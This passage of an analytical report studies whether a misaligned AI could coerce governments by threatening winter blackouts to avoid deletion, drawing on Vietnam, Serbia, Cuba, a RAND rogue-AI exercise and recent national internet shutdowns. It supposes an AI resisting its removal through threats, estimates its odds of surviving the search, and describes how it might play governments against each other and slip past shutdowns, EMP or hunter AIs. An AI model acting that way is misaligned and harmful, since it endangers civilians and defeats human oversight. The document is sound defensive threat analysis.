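According to Arreguín-Toft, the North Vietnamese feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their war aims because of it. In his own reports, McNamara put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. The American air force blamed how the campaign was run, and some officials thought it had hit the wrong targets or hit the right ones too lightly. A heavier campaign might have had a different result, but McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant something close to genocide.

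The United States withdrew from Vietnam in 1973 even though it was losing far less than its opponent, so anyone comparing daily losses would have predicted the wrong winner. Mack attributed the withdrawal to the two sides' unequal stakes. Arreguín-Toft argued that the bombing of North Vietnam failed because it was an indirect attack on a country that defended itself directly. Both explanations may be right, and one case can't settle the question.

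Vietnam is a doubtful guide to the January scenario because both the defender and the attacker were different. North Vietnam was largely rural, so it depended less on electricity than a modern city does, and its leaders had no election to fear. The prospect of mass killing repelled McNamara and would have enraged many American voters, but a misaligned AI might have no such limit. It would still have a practical reason for restraint, since people who have died or fled cannot carry out its demands.

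### Serbia, 1999

NATO began bombing Serbia on 24 March 1999, after the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, refused to sign an agreement that would have ended Serbian control of the province of Kosovo. Many allied leaders expected him to give in within days. He accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, after 71 days. By then the targets included bridges, factories, fuel depots and the electricity supply.

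*The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, examines why Milosevic held out against NATO's bombing and why he gave in. He had built his career on Serbian rule in Kosovo, and conceding without a fight might have lost him power. He expected the bombing to be short and Russia to stand by him, and he thought that refugees, dead civilians and captured pilots would split the alliance. He was wrong on each point. Driving some 700,000 refugees into neighbouring countries made NATO more determined, and Russia eventually endorsed NATO's main demands.

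At first the public rallied behind Milosevic in angry defiance, as Dafoe and colleagues might have predicted. After about a month people grew tired and anxious, and the mood worsened as the bombing reached bridges and power grids. Opposition parties and elected officials called for a negotiated settlement. People worried about soldiers' lives protested in towns that had traditionally supported Milosevic's party. When he conceded, nobody demonstrated against it, not even the nationalists who had vowed to keep foreign troops out of Kosovo.

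Hosmer argues that the public's weariness made it safe for Milosevic to make concessions that might have brought him down in March, but not that the public forced him to give in. More direct pressure came from his associates, who were losing factories and whose families in Belgrade were living with air-raid alarms and power cuts. In Hosmer's view, though, the most important reason for settling was fear of further destruction. The Serbian leaders took the terms they received on 2 June as an ultimatum, and believed that if they refused, NATO would destroy the country's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories.

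This account may be unreliable because much of it depends on what Milosevic and his circle said, and a leader who has given in has good reason to claim that refusing would have led to many deaths. The study's sponsor also had an interest in showing that bombing works. But the timing supports the idea that the ultimatum and Russia's support for it mattered. Hardship had been building for ten weeks, and Milosevic accepted the day after the Russian-backed terms arrived.

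Other explanations fit less well or cover only part of the decision:

- Damage to the army probably had little effect. Most of NATO's weapons were aimed at military targets, but the ground forces survived largely intact, and Serbian officials did not cite their losses as a major reason. This is awkward for Pape's theory.
- Milosevic probably worried about a future invasion, though Hosmer thinks it seemed a more distant threat than bombing. Moscow apparently believed that an invasion was coming, and this helped persuade it to back NATO's terms. So the threat may have worked mainly through Serbia's ally.
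- Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* suggests that he was taking part in a secret Russian plan to keep north-eastern Kosovo for Serbia. Russian troops reached the provincial capital, but Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania closed their airspace to reinforcements, and the plan failed.

If Prospect's account is right, Milosevic thought he was giving up less than he appeared to be, and Russia had not abandoned him as completely as Hosmer believes. But that account would not explain why he needed the bombing to stop. The hardship and the threat of more explain that, whatever he hoped to keep.

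NATO attacked several kinds of infrastructure, and nobody can separate the effect of losing electricity from that of the rest. In Hosmer's account, the prospect of future harm was important, and NATO still had a great deal left to destroy in June. An AI that cut all the region's power on the first day, however, would have used its main threat and would need a second region or some other service to threaten next.

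### Cuba, 2026

The United States has restricted Cuba's fuel supply since January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that sold Cuba oil. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* reports that the country had three nationwide blackouts in March alone, although years of underinvestment had already weakened its grid. American officials wanted Cuba to open its economy and politics, and possibly to remove its president, Miguel Díaz-Canel.

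Economic concessions followed the pressure. In February the government began to let private firms import fuel, and in March it announced that Cubans abroad could own businesses on the island. *Blackout economics* (2026) calls these changes the most significant liberalisation since the 1990s and attributes them to American pressure. The government approved further market reforms in June. Its foreign minister called these a matter of absolute sovereignty and complained that Washington had responded with new sanctions (Rodríguez, 2026, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*).

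Cuba has resisted the larger demands. It formally rejected an offer of fuel in return for privatising the energy sector, according to *Trump Proposes Fuel Aid to Cuba with a Major Condition* (Jimenez, 2026). An earlier proposal to exchange American oil for the sale of the state oil company and the removal of Díaz-Canel also failed, according to a Miami Herald investigation described in *Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted* (Castillo, 2026). *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that by October the talks had stalled over the same demand for Díaz-Canel's removal.

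Meanwhile the hardship continued. In May a Cuban minister told reporters that the country had no fuel oil or diesel, the German broadcaster DW reported. In August the journalist Andrea Rodriguez (2026) described a 72-year-old woman rushing to cook beans at three in the morning when the power came on for 20 minutes. Peralta (2026) reported in *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* that the crisis was still getting worse in mid-November while Washington negotiated with the Castro family.

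After ten months of pressure, the United States had some reforms and a negotiation, but not the change of leadership or the privatised energy sector it had asked for. Cuba might have made some of the reforms anyway, because its economy was failing before January. The pattern fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding that demands for new leaders are harder to win, though Cuba could still concede more.

Cubans have had some electricity for much of this time, and they haven't had to get through a cold winter. They have also had occasional relief, such as the Russian tanker that delivered more than 700,000 barrels of oil around the start of April, the first shipment in three months. Trump said he didn't mind the delivery (*Russian Oil Arrives, But Blockade Continues*, Belly of the Beast, 2026). An AI might be less willing to let a tanker through, but it would also have more trouble stopping one than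 the US government would.

### When governments concede

Whether a society concedes seems to depend a great deal on its hope of relief from outside. Milosevic gave in when he lost Russia's backing. North Vietnam could reasonably hope that American voters would tire of the war, and they did. In the January scenario, relief would come from engineers, generators and neighbouring grids. A government with a believable date for restoring power, even a month away, would be better able to hold out than one with no plan.

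Leaders are also more likely to concede when the demand is small and they can stay in power after granting it. Serbia lost control of a province, but Milosevic kept his office for the time being and proclaimed a victory. Cuba's leaders have given up some control of the economy but have so far refused to give up the president. A demand to let a hostile AI keep running falls somewhere between these. Granting it would not immediately remove any minister from office, but ministers might find it very hard to present as a victory.

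Serbia's leaders also had reason to think the bombing would stop once they complied. Cuba's leaders saw new sanctions follow their reforms, which gave them less reason to expect that further reforms would bring relief. If an AI answered a concession with another demand, it would likewise give a society less reason to expect relief from conceding again.

These conditions are drawn from a handful of cases, and in Serbia they all appeared within a few weeks, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Splits among the powerful are especially hard to judge from outside. Milosevic's associates pressed him to settle. The United States has negotiated with Raúl Castro's grandson while demanding the removal of Cuba's president. This looks like an attempt to divide the Cuban leadership, but it had not worked by November.

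Serbia also shows that a government's decision can depend only loosely on what its people endure. Milosevic refused to concede in March and conceded in June, both times because he thought the alternative would endanger his rule. Between the two decisions, the public mood, the damage and his allies had changed. Ministers in the January scenario might reverse their decision in a similar way. In the first week, an angry public would see conceding as cowardice, and some ministers would lose their jobs over it, but a month later the same public might be relieved if they conceded.

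An AI would then have to avoid removal through the weeks when people were angry, until they grew tired. If this took as long as it did for NATO, at the illustrative removal risk of 2 per cent a day, the AI would have about a 24 per cent chance of still operating when the government was ready to give in. A complete blackout in winter would probably exhaust people faster than the bombing of Serbia did, which would improve the AI's chance. But investigators would be searching for the machines the AI ran on throughout those weeks, whereas Serbia could not attack the bases NATO's planes returned to.

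## Crisis exercises and response studies: whether governments would cut power or networks themselves

A government threatened with a blackout could itself cut power to data centres where it believes the AI is running, or disconnect a region from the internet so that copies of the AI elsewhere cannot send commands to the grid. A government willing to do this is harder to coerce, because threatening it with an outage achieves little if it would accept one for its own reasons.

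Suppose the AI threatens a blackout that would do 60 units of harm, and ministers are already willing to cause an outage that does 40 units of harm to remove the AI. They must then value its removal at more than 40 units. The threat raises the harm they must accept from 40 to 60 units, so it changes their decision only if they value removal at less than 60.

An outage that the government chooses can also set back the AI by stopping its machines or separating its copies, although an AI in storage may be able to wait out a power cut. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* considers kill switches as leverage in this kind of contest. However, a self-imposed outage uses up some of the public's patience. A household that has already spent a week without heating to help the search will be less able to endure a blackout that the AI causes.

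### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND rehearsed such a decision over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven current or former principals. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, and another had only one.

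The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents made no demands and did not communicate at all, so the exercise tested responses to an attack but not to coercion.

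The players held back because they did not know who had launched the attack, and the best response to China conflicted with the best response to an AI. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise to head off Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly.

The week's delay was scripted, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. But at the illustrative removal risk of 2 per cent a day, an AI that nobody looked for during the first week would avoid a 13 per cent chance of removal. The AI in the January scenario gives up most of this advantage by making its demand, since hardly anyone else would black out a region to stop a developer from deleting that AI.

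The players listed several responses that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected and to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the attack reached it. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they also looked for ways to strike back, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

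Smith and colleagues do not report any group choosing a nationwide shutdown of power or networks. All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out such a shutdown, and asked instead for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. They also wanted to know how emergency measures would affect the economy and daily life. But the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. An AI that kept threatening new blackouts would create this uncertainty.

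The players seem to have been willing to accept some disruption, but they could not target it. They did not know which systems were most exposed, or how the government would get the companies that owned them to act. This may also have spared them the harder choice of whether to order a shutdown.

An exercise like this can show which facts officials ask for and which options occur to them, which is what RAND designed it to find out. It can't show how many deaths they would accept in the third week of a real crisis, because no participant lost heating or a relative during the two hours or had to face voters afterwards. Two of the groups discussed how the public would react, but they disagreed about whether civilians should be encouraged to destroy dangerous machines themselves. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a similar exercise with elected politicians, in which members of two congressional committees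 faced an AI agent, but the agent played the Chinese government rather than an AI with aims of its own.

### Responses that could hurt people more than the AI

Vermeer (2025), one of the exercise's designers, also examined three of the most extreme responses in detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens people on a large scale. He considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. The AI in the paper may be able to survive without human maintainers, which makes it a more dangerous opponent than the one in the January scenario.

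His most useful contribution to the question of resolve is the test that an extreme response makes sense only if it damages the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it damages people's ability to survive and keep responding. He states this for electromagnetic pulse, but it applies equally well to any outage a government imposes on its own people.

Whether cutting off more of the network reduces total losses depends on how it affects the search for the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the humans lose 10 units a day until they remove the AI, and have a 2 per cent chance of removing it each day. The search then takes 50 days on average, so they can expect to lose 500 units. If cutting off more of the network raises the daily loss to 15 units but also raises the daily chance of removal to 10 per cent, the search takes 10 days on average and they lose only 150. But if the cut mainly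 hampers the investigators, and the chance falls to 1 per cent, the search takes 100 days on average and they lose 1,500, three times as much as without the cut, even though the government has shown the same resolve.

Electromagnetic pulse would be an unreliable weapon against an AI. Vermeer estimates that a single high-altitude nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. The damage would also be hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, while the power grid is more exposed. An AI with protected backups could therefore survive an attack that left people without the electricity and computers they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions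 for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it has the same weakness. One method is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies stored elsewhere had expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. As Vermeer observes, the system solves a human problem, so its loss might hardly affect a capable AI.

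The large companies that carry traffic between networks could also stop announcing their routes. That would make most of the internet unreachable, at least until the AI found other paths through systems it controlled. A government could also disconnect cables and the exchanges, which are the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of the more than 1,000 exchanges, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still have to organise that without the internet.

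The last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Some would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others would hunt it down and delete it. The hunters would have an advantage because a government could give them whole data centres, while their target had to steal computing power from many scattered machines. But a hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, and removing the limits could turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

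He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and he told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they lack global reach. But he suggests that if authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse.

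The AI in the January scenario runs in only three data centres, so local measures are well suited to stopping it. Cutting power to its third site would do the public very little harm if investigators knew where it was. If they knew only the region, they might have to black out a second population to reach it, and if the AI had copied itself to thousands of machines abroad, no domestic outage would be enough. A government would therefore have to impose more hardship in the cases where it was less likely to succeed.

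### Governments that have cut their own networks

Several governments shut down their own communications in 2025 and 2026, at real cost to their people.

| Shutdown | Circumstances | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | War with Israel | Nearly two weeks |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Earlier regional cuts to "prevent vice" | 48 hours |
| Iran, January 2026 | Anti-government protests | About 19 days |
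| Iran, February to May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 87 days |
| Moscow, March 2026 (mobile only) | Ukrainian drone attacks | 19 days |

Iran's internet shutdown of June 2025 comes closest to a government cutting its own networks to stop an attacker from using them. Bloomberg's *Iran Shuts Down Internet in Bid to Tackle Mounting Cyber Attacks* (2025) reports that the communications ministry called the measure necessary because the enemy was abusing the network. Traffic to and from the rest of the world fell by about 90 per cent, according to Filterwatch's *Iran's Stealth Blackout* (2025). The authorities began lifting the restrictions when a ceasefire took hold (Combs, 2025).

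Iran's second shutdown of 2026 went much further. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measured a fall to well under 1 per cent of previous levels on 28 February. Traffic began to recover on 26 May, when it peaked at 40 per cent of the year's earlier maximum. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* quotes an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce who put the direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day. Over 87 days, that is about $3 billion. He also said that 300,000 to 500,000 people could lose their jobs, and asked the government what cost-benefit analysis it had done before deciding.

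In January, Iran's communications minister estimated that the average internet business could survive about 20 days offline (IntelliNews, *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*). A month later, his government began a shutdown more than four times that long. A state can evidently continue a shutdown well past the point at which its own officials expect serious damage, at least when other people bear it.

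In Russia, the Federal Security Service (FSB) decides whether to cut networks. Prokopenko (2026), in *Russia’s Elite Conflict Over Internet Restrictions Does Not Herald Regime Collapse*, cites a report that the FSB ordered the Moscow shutdown by giving mobile operators a map of the base stations to close. Human Rights Watch's *Russia internet shutdowns escalate* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, businesses lost about 1 billion roubles a day. That is roughly a dollar a day per Moscow resident, compared with about 40 cents per person in the Iranian estimate. These losses are much smaller than those from a winter blackout, which would also kill people.

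*Worse than drones* (Svetlov and Koneva, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of about 2,700 Russians, in which 55 per cent feared losing mobile internet and 52 per cent feared the effects of the drone attacks that the shutdowns were meant to stop. The government's approval ratings did not drop when the shutdowns became routine in 2025, but they fell by 4 or 5 per cent in early 2026. Svetlov and Koneva attribute that fall to several causes, including prices and tiredness with the war. Prokopenko adds that such ratings measure people's readiness to declare support more than the support itself.

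The authorities also banned protests against the restrictions in at least 40 cities, and police detained at least 19 people on the day of the rallies. Complaints from officials, some of whom needed the internet to prepare for the September elections, had more effect. In April President Putin ordered the government to work with the FSB to keep payments and public services running during future shutdowns, which the FSB could still order.

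A government might try a similar partial shutdown in January, when it would want to keep hospitals and banks connected. Iran exempted favoured institutions and later sold access to businesses. A spokesman for Iran's guilds pointed out that a connected shop gains nothing if its customers are offline, so exemptions may save less than planners expect.

The Afghan shutdown had no such preparation. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes paralysed banks, grounded planes and chaotic hospitals. The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025) reports that the networks returned after two days, and that the Taliban denied having banned the internet and blamed worn-out cables. A government that denies causing an outage can't gain a reputation for resolve from it.

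These cases may not show how much governments will sacrifice for security, because a shutdown can also help a government control its people. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that Iran's 2026 restrictions began with the protests, before the war. Some Russian regions with no reported drone attacks also lost mobile internet. A government that wants its citizens offline anyway is sacrificing less than it appears to. Ministers in a democracy would gain less from a shutdown and would answer to voters for it.

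The shutdowns also may not have worked. A defence expert quoted in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) called the Russian method "quite a desperate tactic" because of the economic loss and disruption involved, and added that many drones have other ways to navigate. In September 2026 Iran's first vice-president said that blocking websites had weakened the country's security during its recent wars because so many people used tools to get around the blocks (Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*). He was talking about routine filtering, not a full shutdown, but by his account the policy fails Vermeer's test.

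Precautionary power cuts are more familiar in democracies. Californian electricity companies switch off lines in high winds to avoid starting wildfires, as they did during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. People tolerate these cuts partly because the power comes back when the wind drops. A government searching for an AI could not promise an end date, and the AI could wait for the power to return before acting.

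### How many governments would have to agree

Iran cut itself off within hours because the state controls the country's connections to the outside world. In the United States, private companies own most of the networks and data centres, and the players in RAND's exercise were unsure how the government would get them to act together. Even a government determined to act could lose days finding out whom to call. The players thought some machines might need physical off-switches installed years in advance. One group also noted that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to arrange a shutdown.

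Acting abroad is harder still. Of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so a few friendly governments could in principle agree to switch the servers off. But most of the companies that carry traffic between networks are probably outside the United States. Vermeer concludes that governments would have to act quickly with partners, and that they need to plan this before a crisis. Players in all four runs of the exercise wanted China's cooperation against a rogue AI, and said that a private channel for discussing this risk should be set up beforehand. They also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, which would make it harder to ask for help.

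One willing country could end the coercion alone, because it would only have to remove the AI from its own grid, even if copies survived abroad. Deleting the AI would require every country that hosted a copy to act. If there were ten such countries and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 per cent. Governments influence each other, so the real chance could be higher, but one firm refusal would leave a copy in existence.

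Those other governments would also have less at stake. The AI would be threatening to freeze another country's citizens, while the data centre they had to switch off might serve their own hospitals and banks. The AI could approach each government separately, promise to leave that country's grid alone and ask only that the government do nothing. That is a much smaller demand than the one it made of the first government, and a government could comply without announcing anything.
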